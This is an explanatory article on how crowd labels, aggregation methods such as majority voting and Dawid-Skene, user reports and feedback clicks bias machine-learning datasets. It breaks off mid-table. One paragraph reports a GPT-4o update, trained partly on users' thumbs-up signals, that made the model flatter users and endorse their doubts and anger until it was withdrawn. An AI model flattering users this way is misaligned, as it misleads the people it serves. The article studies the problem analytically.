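# How crowd labels and user complaints bias machine learning data

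## What are crowd labels and complaint signals, and how do they become data?

Many machine learning systems learn from recorded human judgements. To build software that finds abusive comments, for example, a company first needs many comments that people have already sorted into abusive and acceptable. Companies and researchers get most of these judgements by paying crowds of people, usually online workers, to read and judge items. These people are called annotators, and a label that combines several annotators' judgements is a crowd label. People also report problems without being asked, as when they flag a post or call a city hotline about a broken street light. The record that the organisation stores of such a report is a complaint signal. Chatbot users also leave reactions, such as a thumbs-up or a vote between two answers, which are called feedback signals.

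Crowd labels and complaint data depend on who judged, who complained, and how someone combined their responses. A majority's view or an existing inequality can enter the data at any of these points and then reach software whose developers treat the data as fact.

Suppose one reader replies to another under a news story about a housing estate: "People like you are why this town is finished." The comment contains no slur or swear word, and it might be aimed at a property developer or at an immigrant family who had written in.

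### The comment goes to annotators

Crowd raters for Civil Comments, an archive of comments from news sites, labelled each comment "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic". Toxicity is the usual term in this field for rude, disrespectful or abusive language. According to *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026), the raters saw each comment without the one it answered, so nobody judging the line about the town would have known who "you" was. Most comments had four raters. Yue and Vance count a comment as toxic when at least half of its raters call it toxic or very toxic, so with four raters the line would need two such ratings to count as toxic.

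An aggregation rule turns several judgements into one gold label, the single answer that a dataset's makers treat as correct. These rules vary. In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) surveyed 135 hate speech datasets and found that 48 used a simple majority, 27 brought in extra annotators from outside the original pool, and eight settled disputes in meetings. Nine discarded disputed items, which would remove borderline comments like this one.

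For *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues collected tweets containing terms from a public list of hateful vocabulary and asked crowd workers to mark each as hate speech, as offensive but not hateful, or as neither. The workers got a written definition and a warning that an offensive word does not by itself make a tweet hate speech. At least three people judged each tweet, and the majority's answer became the label. This produced 24,802 labelled tweets. A majority chose "hate speech" for only 5% of them, and all the workers did for 1.3%, so most tweets labelled hate speech had at least one worker who disagreed, which the label doesn't record.

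### The comment draws a complaint

The same line posted on a social network becomes labeled data only if a user sees it, objects to it and thinks reporting it is worth the effort. A reviewer then has to rule on it, and the company has to keep a record of the ruling.

Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023), in *Cleaning Up the Streets*, interviewed 25 people, most of them from marginalised groups, who had recently flagged posts. The interviewees mostly relied on their own sense of right and wrong, then picked the closest category on the platform's menu. Few had consulted the platform's rules. Some flagged a post because a friend asked them to. They had different ideas about whether software or a person would read the report. The company therefore receives one person's objection, recorded under one of the company's own categories.

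Platforms handle user reports differently. YouTube acts on a flagged video only after trained reviewers have checked it, unless the video is spam or a re-upload of one it has already ruled against. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses software alone to decide some reports and people to decide others. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) explains that reports on the network Bluesky go to "labelers", services that can attach a label to a post; the app then hides the post, covers it with a warning or just displays the label, depending on the user's settings.

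The ruling then becomes training data. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* describes reviewers marking which policy a post broke, and calls the result "labeling data" for its detection software. Google's *How YouTube evolves and enforces its policies* similarly describes the use of reviewers' decisions on videos that software had flagged. Researchers use such rulings too. Wang and colleagues note that nearly all hate speech datasets with millions of entries took their labels from a platform's own moderation decisions.

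Complaints are only part of this stream, and their share has fallen at Meta. Meta reports that its reviewers once spent the vast majority of their time on user-reported content, much of it mild or clearly within the rules, and that many of those decisions did little to improve its software. It now ranks content for review by severity, speed of spread and likelihood of breaking a rule. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated in March 2026, describes a phased move towards letting AI systems enforce the rules first. Users can still report posts, and the company compares each new system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deploying it.

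A comment that nobody reports does not appear in the complaint log. The reporting rate is the share of real problems that somebody reports, and the log becomes misleading when that rate differs between groups. If two groups each receive 1,000 abusive comments, and people report 20% of the abuse aimed at the first group and 5% of the abuse aimed at the second, the log holds 200 cases for the first and 50 for the second. Anyone who reads the log as a count of abuse will wrongly conclude that the first group suffers four times as much. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) applies this reasoning to the grooming of children. Only children who are mature enough to see the point of reporting, and not under an offender's influence, will report, so the reports are biased, and that bias passes into the labels and then the model.

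Feedback signals become data more directly, often with no reviewer in between. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to its GPT-4o model. During training, OpenAI scored the model's answers with several reward signals and adjusted the model towards answers that scored well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI also used similar clicks to help evaluate a trial with a small number of users before launch, and the trial went well. It released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later, because the model had become noticeably more likely to flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger.

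### Why a biased test set hides a biased model

In supervised learning, a developer gives a model a training set of many examples with gold labels, and the model adjusts itself until its answers come close to those labels. The developer keeps other labelled examples back as a test set, runs the finished model on them, and counts how often its answers match. "90% accurate" means the model agreed with the gold labels nine times in ten. If similar people labelled both sets in the same way, learning their bias will help the model match the test labels and raise its score.

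A test that treats the coders' labels as correct can't detect a bias in those labels. Such a test showed that the tweet classifier got almost 40% of the hate speech wrong. But the coders tended to treat racist and homophobic terms as hateful and sexist ones as merely offensive, and a classifier that did the same would not score lower for it. Davidson and colleagues noticed this tendency by reading the tweets.

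To catch such a slant, a developer needs test labels from a different source, and these are rare. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) used one of the few datasets that have them, with records of 856 school pupils. The dataset contains both people's guesses about how the pupils would do and the pupils' actual results, so a model can be trained on the guesses and tested on the results. *ABCFair* points out that without the second set of labels, a developer who removes bias from a model's predictions sees its measured accuracy fall, because the test labels share the bias. No comparable outcome exists for checking whether the line about the town was abusive.

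### Random error and systematic bias

Not every mistake in a label does this kind of damage. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labelling as a measurement, like a survey answer or a blood pressure reading, and split it into parts:

Y = μ + β + ρ + σ

Here Y is the label an annotator gives on one occasion, μ is the true value, β is the error from the item's difficulty, ρ is the annotator's stable tendency, and σ is a one-time slip. Their examples use true-or-false claims. An annotator who accepts that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, then rejects the same claim on a second pass, has slipped (σ). One who lacks medical knowledge and rejects a true claim about vitamin D both times has a stable tendency (ρ).

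If slips are independent, their effect on the average shrinks with the square root of the number of annotators, so four annotators halve it and a hundred cut it to a tenth. The stable tendencies average out to the typical leaning of the pool, which is zero only if the leanings cancel. Hiring more annotators from the same pool therefore gives a more precise measure of that pool's opinion, but it doesn't bring the label closer to the truth if the pool as a whole leans one way.

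The two kinds of error also affect learning programs differently, as Reidsma and Carletta (2008) showed by simulation in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*. They generated 3,000 items with known correct labels and corrupted the labels as a human coder might. They then trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items and tested it on the other 1,000, against both the corrupted and the correct labels. When the simulated coder made random mistakes, the network mostly did not learn them, and it scored higher against the correct labels than against the corrupted ones. When the coder instead overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. With enough overuse, the score against the corrupted labels, which is what an ordinary test measures, was higher than the score against the correct ones.

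All of this assumes that a correct answer exists, as it does for Venus. For toxicity, Chew and colleagues allow that each annotator may have their own true value, in which case some of the apparent error is a difference of opinion.

### What agreement between annotators can tell

Dataset makers usually defend their labels by reporting inter-annotator agreement, a measure of how often different people gave the same item the same label. The raw percentage can be misleadingly high when most items get the same label. Suppose two annotators each call 10% of comments toxic. Even if they chose which ones at random, they would agree on 82% of comments, because both would label most comments non-toxic. Cohen's kappa, the most common correction, subtracts this chance agreement from the observed agreement and divides by the largest possible improvement over chance. If the two annotators actually agree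 on 91% of comments, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha similarly corrects for chance and can handle many annotators and missing labels.

A high agreement score shows that annotators are consistent. James (2026) stresses in *Counting on Consensus* that it does not show they are right, and that oversimplified or biased instructions can also produce high agreement. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.813 for a set of Bluesky posts. Two of its co-authors judged the posts, and a third settled disputes. The kappa is good evidence that the two applied the rules alike, but very little can be concluded from it about how anyone else would read the posts.

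Computational linguists have long treated an agreement score of 0.8 between annotators as a sign of reliable data and 0.67 as tolerable. In the simulation by Reidsma and Carletta, overuse of a label inflated test scores when agreement was in the tolerable range, and sometimes when it was above 0.8. In a more recent study of language models as annotators, Yue and Vance examined comments that crowd raters had judged non-toxic. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without the word "you" as toxic and 51% of those with four or more second-person words, compared with 6% and 10% for a single crowd rater. Replies deep in a thread address someone more often, so Haiku's labels show toxicity rising as a conversation goes on, while the crowd's labels show it falling slightly. Yue and Vance also prove that a labeller with a kappa of 0.9 against the crowd could still report a clear rise or a clear fall.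 Because the comparison uses the crowd's judgments as the benchmark, it reveals the model's bias but can't detect any bias in the crowd's own labels.

### Whose majority?

"Majority" can mean at least three things when people defend a label by saying that the majority agreed with it, as they often do. A label can easily have a majority in one sense but not in another.

"The majority" can mean most of the annotators, who may be very few people. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) examines one hate speech dataset with 27,665 posts, 18 annotators and about three judgements per post, so for most posts, two annotators who agreed could decide the label. The majority can also mean most of the users who respond by flagging, voting or clicking a thumb, and these users are self-selected. Or it can mean most of a population,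 such as a country's residents or a platform's users, which neither annotation nor complaints measure unless somebody draws a proper sample.

The line about the town could get a different verdict depending on how judgments are collected. Two of three annotators pass it, not knowing who "you" is. Nine readers report it, and since people who thought the comment was fine have no equivalent button to press, every response is an objection. A survey might find the public evenly split. Nearly everyone in the target group, meaning the people the comment is about or aimed at, might object and still be outvoted in the survey and absent among the annotators.

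### Two claims to test

One criticism of crowd data is that it encodes the views of whoever dominates the pool of contributors. Work by Prabhakaran and colleagues, which compared each annotator's answers with the majority label, offers some support. For the emotion "disgust", 27 of 82 annotators had very low agreement with the majority; for judgements of whether a text was positive, more than 450 of 1,481 did. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that some of these annotators may have worked carelessly or misread the task. The strong form of the criticism would require labels to change when the make-up of the pool changes, and annotators to disagree more between social groups than within them.

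Checking that requires knowing who the annotators were. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) introduces a statistical model that uses annotators' backgrounds to remove noise while keeping systematic disagreement. On synthetic data, the model recovered the true labels better than ordinary aggregation did. But 78 of the 135 datasets in the survey by Wang and colleagues report nothing about their annotators' demographics.

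The other claim is that systems built on these signals reproduce existing social inequalities. This requires more evidence, because the slant has to fall on people who are already worse off, the model has to learn it, and the model's output has to change what happens to them. The learning step, at least, is easy to demonstrate. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) flipped a share of a disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training data. This harmed the models' fairness considerably more than having too few members of the group in the data, and when a fifth of those labels were flipped, it was better to leave the group out of training altogether. The flips were artificial, so whether real annotators and complainants make similar errors has to be tested. Complaints can also work against inequality, when the people a classifier has failed report what it missed.

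## How does a majority vote erase a minority's judgement?

Majority voting is the most common way to combine annotators' judgements, and it often works well for questions of fact. Suppose five people separately judge whether the animal in a blurred photograph is a dog or a wolf. If each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84% of the time.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the reasoning in 1785. In the modern version set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, every voter has the same chance p of being right, p is above one half, and whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is. For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is then

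P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n

Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. For the photograph, the terms for three, four and five right answers are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, which add up to 0.837. As n grows, the total rises towards 1.

The theorem assumes that a correct answer exists independently of the vote and that voters' errors are independent. Keeping voters apart doesn't guarantee independent errors, because annotators who never meet can still make the same mistake after seeing the same misleading evidence. Showing the line about the town to twenty more Civil Comments raters would not have revealed who "you" was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that some tasks mislead most people, and on those each voter's chance of being right drops below one half. Adding voters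 then makes a wrong majority more likely.

### A pool with two readings

Suppose 80% of an annotator pool belongs to group M and 20% to group T, and the annotators are judging a post about group T. If 20% of the M annotators and 90% of the T annotators would call the post abusive, an annotator picked at random would call it abusive with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34.

The same formula, with p = 0.34, gives the chance that most of a panel calls the post abusive. For five annotators, the chances of exactly three, four and five "abusive" votes are 0.171, 0.044 and 0.005, or 22% in total. The table shows how this total changes as the panel grows.

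| Annotators per post | Majority is right about the photograph | Majority calls the post about T abusive | At least one T member is on the panel | Two separate panels give the post about T the same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78% | 27% | 49% | 61% |
| 5 | 84% | 22% | 67% | 66% |
| 11 | 92% | 13% | 91% | 77% |

In a large panel, about 34% of the votes are for "abusive", so that label always loses. A panel of three can reach an "abusive" majority by chance, for instance by including two members of T. This is much rarer in a panel of eleven. Almost every panel of that size includes somebody from T, but "abusive" wins only about one time in eight.

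The last column shows why a careful dataset maker might not notice the problem. If she had the post labelled twice, with fresh annotators each time, larger panels would agree with each other more often than smaller ones, and she could reasonably take that as a sign of better data. But to change the label that large panels give this post, she would have to change the pool so that T made up more than 43% of it.

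Whether the majority label is wrong here depends on what "abusive" means. If the post contains a coded insult that T members recognise and most M members don't, the label is wrong. A random annotator then has only a 34% chance of being right, and a bigger panel does worse. If T members have misread a harmless phrase, the majority label is right. If whether the post is abusive depends only on how people take it, Condorcet's theorem doesn't apply, and the label reflects which group had more people in the pool. The arithmetic is the same in all three cases, so a dataset maker can't tell from the vote which one applies.

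In their survey of hate speech datasets, Wang and colleagues say majority voting assumes that a true label is obtainable and desirable, and that consensus reflects it. They think a single label is appropriate when the dataset's makers have written a rule and want everybody to apply it the same way, but counterproductive when the makers want to record the range of opinion.

Annotators can disagree even when they have a written rule. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates three reasons. An annotator may misunderstand the task, for example by judging a user's question when the instructions asked about the chatbot's answer. The rule may be vague, as when a ban on "offensive language" doesn't settle whether a teacher may quote it. Or annotators may hold different values. Better training would help with misunderstanding and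 clearer wording with vagueness, but a difference in values requires someone to decide whose view should count. A majority vote treats all three the same way and doesn't show which one caused the split. Oesterling and colleagues concede that vagueness and differences in values are often hard to separate, because clarifying a rule usually means choosing somebody's values.

### Other quality steps can do the same

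Averaging the labels would give the post about T a score of 0.34, which keeps some trace of the objection but doesn't show who objected. A post that a third of every group disliked would get about the same score. Prabhakaran and colleagues make this point about datasets that publish only the percentage of annotators who chose each label. Readers of such a dataset can see that people disagreed, but not whether the same people kept disagreeing. If a developer later labels every post scoring above 0.5 as abusive, the result is a majority vote again.

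Some dataset makers drop the items on which annotators disagree. Three annotators would all agree on the post about T only 33% of the time, so this rule would remove two thirds of such posts. Of those that remained, 88% would carry the label "not abusive". A test set built this way would contain few contested posts, so a model could score well without handling them.

Removing unreliable annotators is harder to object to, because some crowd workers click through without reading. But a common way to find them is to look for people who disagree with everybody else. Suppose a batch of posts all split the pool like the post about T, and panels of five label them by majority vote. A worker who clicks "not abusive" every time, without reading, would match the label on 78% of the posts. A careful M member would match it on 67%, and a careful T member on 28%. A filter based on agreement would remove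 the T member first and keep the worker who read nothing.

Real spammers behave somewhat like this one. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three common filters on two datasets whose makers had kept the responses of known spammers. One held 123 annotators' safety ratings of 350 chatbot conversations, and the other held 207 crowd workers' answers to a survey about their work. Spammers made up 15% of the annotators in the first and 19% in the second. Most of them were statistically indistinguishable from honest annotators, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer over and over. The filters worked better on simulated spammers who answered at random, as designers of such filters tend to assume spammers do.

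On the safety ratings, the filters did best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2–4% of annotators. On the survey, no filter classified people more accurately than keeping everyone. Once the filters removed more than about 5%, the average label moved away from what the honest annotators had said. Fleisig and colleagues recommend adding other evidence, such as time spent on the task or test questions with known answers. They tested the filters on only two datasets, because almost nobody keeps spammers' responses. The "known" spammers may also include a few honest people misjudged by the original checks.

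### The Dawid-Skene method

A more sophisticated approach keeps every annotator but gives some of them less weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often each observer made mistakes in patient records when nobody knew the true answer. Dataset makers have since widely adopted their method. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of video clips labelled for states such as boredom and engagement, describes the steps. The program first guesses each clip's correct label from the annotators' votes. It estimates each annotator's error rate by comparing their answers with those guesses. It then uses the error rates to revise the labels, and repeats the last two steps until it reaches a set stopping point.

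This works well if the first guesses are mostly right and the dissenters are mostly careless. Someone who clicks at random gets a high error rate, and their labels soon carry little weight. But the program can only compare annotators with each other. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations Across Simple, Complex, and Multi-Object Annotation* (2023) describes the method as "a popularity contest for labels".

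To see how this affects group T, suppose everyone calls 100 of 1,000 posts abusive and 800 acceptable, while the other 100 split the pool as before. With large panels, the first guess for all 100 contested posts is "acceptable", bringing the acceptable total to 900. A T annotator who calls 90 of the contested posts abusive therefore seems to have a false alarm rate of 10% (90 of 900), while an M annotator who calls 20 of them abusive seems to have a rate of about 2%. In the next round, an "abusive" verdict from the M annotator multiplies the odds that a post is abusive by 45, but the same verdict from the T annotator multiplies them by only 10. So the T annotator, who was already in a minority, now also has a weaker vote. All of her apparent errors are on the posts about T, but a single overall error rate doesn't show this.

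Ivey and colleagues found the same pattern in the simulation they used to test their own model, which estimates a separate label for each group. They created 150 artificial annotators, split 80 to 20 into two groups, and gave each of 500 items five labels. As they raised the share of items on which the groups truly differed, majority voting, Dawid-Skene and three related methods kept recovering the larger group's answers accurately but got more and more of the smaller group's answers wrong. This was almost inevitable, since one label can't match two different answers. The simulation also showed errors in judging the annotators themselves. MACE, a descendant of Dawid-Skene, produced competence scores that correlated only 0.58 with the annotators' true competence, compared with 0.81 for the model that allowed for groups. Somebody relying on the MACE scores could mistake good annotators for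 bad ones.

Losing the spread of opinion also matters when the aim is to predict that spread. In *Subjective Crowd Disagreements for Subjective Data*, Weerasooriya, Luger and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict how a crowd's answers to a social media post would be distributed. The version whose labels were first processed with Dawid-Skene was always close to the worst and often the worst by far. They suggest that Dawid-Skene may have removed disagreement as if it were bad work, but also that each post may have had too few labels for the method to estimate anyone's error rate well.

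When Ivey and colleagues moved from simulated data to real ratings of politeness, however, aggregation generally helped models predict each group's answers, and even a plain majority vote often removed noise. On ratings of offensiveness, neither aggregating the labels nor the method of aggregation made a significant difference. They took this to mean that the groups did not differ systematically in that case. A majority vote can erase a group's judgement only if the group has a distinct one, and how often that happens depends on the annotators.

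### Whose views do real majority labels match?

In 2021 Prabhakaran and colleagues tested whether some groups of annotators agreed with the majority label more than others. They used one of their three datasets, which recorded whether annotators thought a text was positive, and measured each annotator's agreement using kappa. White annotators averaged 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant difference. Differences by gender and by political affiliation were not significant.

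So the majority label fit one racial group slightly better than another. But the standard deviation within each group was about 0.26, roughly five times the gap between them, so knowing an annotator's race would tell you very little about how well the label matched her view. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a literature review, goes further, calling majority voting "a primary site of demographic discrimination" and saying that it typically defaults to a Western, White, male perspective. The 2021 result is consistent with a modest version of that claim for race, in one dataset, and does not support it for gender.

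Most hate speech datasets don't allow even this check, because their makers report nothing about the annotators' demographics. Wang and colleagues also found that 69 of the 135 datasets in their survey don't report their quality checks or describe them unclearly. Researchers who use these datasets can't tell whether the makers removed annotators for dissenting. Where the makers used a simple majority or discarded disputed items, the published gold labels alone don't show who disagreed.

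When a dataset keeps the individual votes, researchers can compare the labels that won with those that lost. Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, did this for two collections of posts labelled for sexism. One collection sorts sexist posts into eleven kinds, five of which are easy to overlook, including backhanded compliments, condescending advice and support for mistreating a particular woman. These five made up 10.9% of the labels under majority voting, but 26.1% when the researchers gave each post the label that the fewest annotators had chosen.

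Some of that rise would happen even if the dissenters were careless. Random mistakes fall across all eleven categories, so a rule that picks the least popular label will produce more of the rare ones. To find out how much was noise, Pandya and colleagues drew 100 disputed posts from each dataset and had an expert judge whether each disagreement had a defensible reason. The expert found such a reason in 69% of cases in one dataset and 76% in the other. For example, some annotators took a remark comparing women to delicate flowers as a compliment, while others found it sexist. Many of the disagreements in the eleven-way dataset arose because a post fitted two categories, the form allowed only one, and most people picked the more obvious one. Information is still lost in these cases, although they don't involve a clash of values.

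These results don't justify letting the minority decide. In the other dataset, the minority rule labelled 34% of the test posts sexist, up from 31% under majority voting, but the two models trained on minority labels classified 43% and 49% of posts as sexist. Lowering the number of votes needed has a similar drawback. Wang and colleagues note that a few datasets give a post the positive label once enough annotators choose it, even if the majority disagrees. If one vote out of five were enough, the post about T would be labelled abusive 87% of the time. But if each annotator wrongly flagged one harmless post in twenty, the same rule would also label 23% of harmless posts abusive.

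### Why the test score does not show the loss

Suppose a classifier labels every post like the one about T "not abusive". If a very large panel set the test labels by majority vote, the classifier gets a perfect score on these posts, even though 20% of M members and 90% of T members would disagree with it. The score doesn't show the developer this disagreement, because majority voting removed T's answer from both the training labels and the test labels.

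Scoring a model against individual annotators reveals some of the disagreement that majority labels hide. *Characterising and Mitigating Aggregation-Bias in Crowdsourced Toxicity Annotations* (Balayn, Mavridis and colleagues, 2018) used Wikipedia comments with about ten judgements each and trained a simple classifier on the majority labels, using a selection that balanced agreed and disputed comments. Its accuracy was 0.76 against majority labels and 0.70 against individual ones. Some drop was unavoidable, because no single answer can match people who disagree with one another. But developers would normally report the higher figure, which overstates how often a reader would agree with the system. After removing 50 likely spammers, the study found that only 0.09% of the workers had sided with the majority every time.

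*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines where an ordinary score does not reveal the problem. It uses HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three crowd workers as hate speech, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts and on 950 of the test posts. On 405 of those 950 (42.6%), all three thought the post was harmful but split over whether it was hateful or merely offensive.

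A standard language model trained on the majority labels was 69% accurate overall, with 80% accuracy on posts where the workers had agreed and 58% on disputed posts. When it was wrong about a post that had split the workers between "hate speech" and "offensive", its average confidence was still 71%, so a moderator who only checked low-confidence decisions would miss many of these errors. Two other versions, which learned from the workers' separate answers, did no better on disputed posts.

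The 58% also treats the majority's choice as the "correct" answer. On 29% of the disputed posts, the model's answer matched that of a worker in the minority and was counted as an error. Disputed posts may also be harder. The gap between 80% and 58% shows that an overall score hides very uneven performance, but not that the minority was right.

It also doesn't show that the workers were divided by values, despite the study's title. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that with three workers per post, a 2–1 split could just mean that one worker misread the post. They tested this using the words that workers had highlighted to justify their labels. Among pairs who chose different labels on the hateful-or-offensive posts, 58% had more than half of their highlighted words in common, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. This suggests that they had read the post and used different thresholds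 for the labels. The overlap is weaker evidence when a short post contains one slur, because even a careless reader would highlight the slur. HateXplain has no information about its workers' backgrounds, so nobody can use it to check whether the outvoted workers had anything in common.

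## How much does it matter who the annotators are?

A few datasets record who their annotators were. In these, groups of annotators label differently on average, but people within each group vary so much that someone's gender or race is a poor guide to their labels.

### Men's and women's labels

In an early comparison, *Like trainer, like bot?*, Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) used about 100,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Ten crowd workers had rated each comment on a five-step scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy contribution". The researchers trained ten classifiers on men's ratings, ten on women's and ten on a mixture. To label each comment that both men and women had rated, they drew ten ratings at random from the group in question, sometimes picking the same person more than once, and averaged them.

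Women gave comments toxicity scores that were 0.043 lower than men's on average, and they agreed with one another slightly less (an alpha of 0.468, against 0.494 for men). Classifiers trained on men's ratings caught 46% of the comments that men considered toxic and 42% of those that women considered toxic. Classifiers trained on women's ratings caught 47% and 43%. Changing who labelled the training data moved the results by only one percentage point, and both kinds of classifier matched men's judgements slightly better.

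The women's labels may simply have been noisier. Men made up 56% of the workers and women 29%, so the ten draws for women more often repeated the same few people. Binns and colleagues chose gender mainly because it gave them large groups of equal size, and they say they draw no general conclusion about gender and offence.

### Identity and experience

For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues asked 17,280 people in the United States to rate 20 comments each. The comments came from a collection of 107,620 posts on Twitter, Reddit and the forum 4chan, and five people rated each one. All five gave the same rating to only 15% of the comments. Raters would probably agree more often on ordinary comments, because Kumar and colleagues deliberately picked many of a kind that had divided people in a pilot.

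They then estimated how each trait changed the odds that somebody would call a random comment at least moderately toxic, holding the other traits constant. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The table converts some of their odds ratios into percentages for a comment that 30% of the comparison group would call toxic.

| Trait | Comparison group | Odds ratio | Share calling the comment toxic |
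|---|---|---|---|
| Religion is very important | Religion is not important | 1.84 | 44% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 41% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 | 39% |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 | 36% |
| Aged 18–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.24 | 35% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 | 33% |
| Woman | Man | 0.95 (not significant) | 29% |
| Has seen toxic content online | Has not | 0.78 | 25% |

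Among these traits, religion and LGBTQ+ identity made the most difference, and belonging to a minority made little. People were asked about their own experience of abuse after rating the comments, so the rating may have influenced their answers. The figures are also averages over all comments, so if a group reacts strongly to comments about itself but like everyone else to the rest, they will understate that strong reaction.

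### Annotators' beliefs

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) selected posts by their content. In their first study, 641 crowd workers in the United States rated 15 posts, five of which expressed prejudice against Black people without using vulgar language. The workers then answered questionnaires about their politics and attitudes, including one that measured racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists.

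The higher people scored on racist beliefs, the less racist they found the five prejudiced posts. The correlation was −0.57, so the belief score accounted for about a third of the variation in people's average ratings. More conservative people also found the posts less racist, with a correlation of −0.44, which accounted for about a fifth of the variation. Gender and race mattered less. Women rated the posts as more racist than men did, by about a third of a standard deviation. Black participants found the posts more offensive than white participants did, with averages of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they rated the posts.

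In the second study, which was closer to ordinary annotation, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post. Annotators with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, but the link was weaker, and Sap and colleagues report no significant effect of politics, gender or race on those ratings. In the first study, ratings of posts in African American English were only very weakly correlated with annotators' racist beliefs and politics (correlations below 0.1). Black and white participants did not differ in how offensive they found these posts, although Sap and colleagues had expected them to.

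Right-leaning annotators can also flag more content than left-leaning ones. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023) asked 109 crowd workers whether tweets directed at public figures were sexist hate speech. It compared their answers with labels agreed by three of the researchers, one a specialist in discrimination and media law. On a yes-or-no question, left-leaning workers matched the researchers' labels 70% of the time, right-leaning workers 63% and centrists 58%. Right-leaning workers flagged 42% of the tweets and left-leaning workers 29%, so general leniency does not explain the right-leaning workers' lower agreement.

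Workers who scored higher on benevolent sexism, a protective but condescending attitude to women, also flagged more tweets and agreed less with the researchers. Men and women did not differ significantly in accuracy. Accuracy here partly measures whether a worker shares the outlook of three researchers, so it can't establish that the left-leaning workers were better judges. But together with Sap's results, these findings show that developers can't correct the labels simply by assuming that conservatives always flag less.

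### Members of the target group and outsiders

Real annotators often do the opposite of those in the invented case of the post about group T, where the target group objected and most other people did not. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups: women, and Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people. They recruited 828 people in the United States, and each post got six ratings, three from members of the group it was about and three from outsiders. The posts were machine-written, and nearly two thirds came with an invented conversation around them.

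Members and outsiders reached different verdicts on 27.5% of the posts, but two panels of three from the same group would also disagree on some posts. If every annotator had a one-in-four chance of calling a post toxic, the majority votes of two such panels would differ 26% of the time. The direction of the disagreement is better evidence of a group difference, because chance would not favour either side. Outsiders called posts toxic more often than members did, especially posts about women and about Black, Jewish and LGBTQ+ people. For posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw.

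The wording of the question may explain part of this. Suvarna and colleagues asked whether a post would be toxic to the target group, so annotators outside that group had to guess how its members would react, and may have called posts toxic when in doubt.

Members of a target group also disagree among themselves. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied three slurs that some members of the targeted groups now use among themselves as a sign of solidarity or pride. Twenty-one annotators from the Black, LGBTQIA+ or women's communities labelled 100 texts for each slur. Their agreement, measured by alpha and averaged over the questions, was 0.06, 0.15 and 0.21 for the three slurs, where 0 is chance agreement. Even when told to suppose that the author belonged to the group, they agreed little on whether a moderation system should report the text as hate speech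 (0.17 to 0.20).

Some of this disagreement came from confusion about the texts. One annotator took a tweet about a "lemonade moment" to be about Beyoncé, and another thought it was nonsense. In other texts the supposed slur referred to a cigarette or a dog. The annotators had no training, and Chance and colleagues found them through organisations for AI researchers, so they were hardly typical of their communities. The study also gives inconsistent counts of how many people labelled each slur. Since no outsiders took part, it can't show whether members agree more with each other than with outsiders. It does show that a developer who asks one member of a community about a reclaimed slur shouldn't expect the next member to give the same answer.

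### Can a person's background predict their labels?

The ecological fallacy is concluding that an individual behaves like the average of their group. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how much information about annotators' backgrounds improves predictions of their labels. They used 111,780 toxicity ratings by 5,002 people, drawn from the data Kumar and colleagues had collected.

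The basic model processed each comment with a shared language model, then used a separate small predictor for each annotator, trained on that person's past labels. A second version added a component shared by everyone in the same demographic group, such as all women or all people aged 25 to 34. A third version was the same as the second, except that it assigned people to groups at random. The scores below, out of 100, combine how many labels of each kind the model found with how often its predictions of that kind were correct.

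| Annotators | No groups | Real groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
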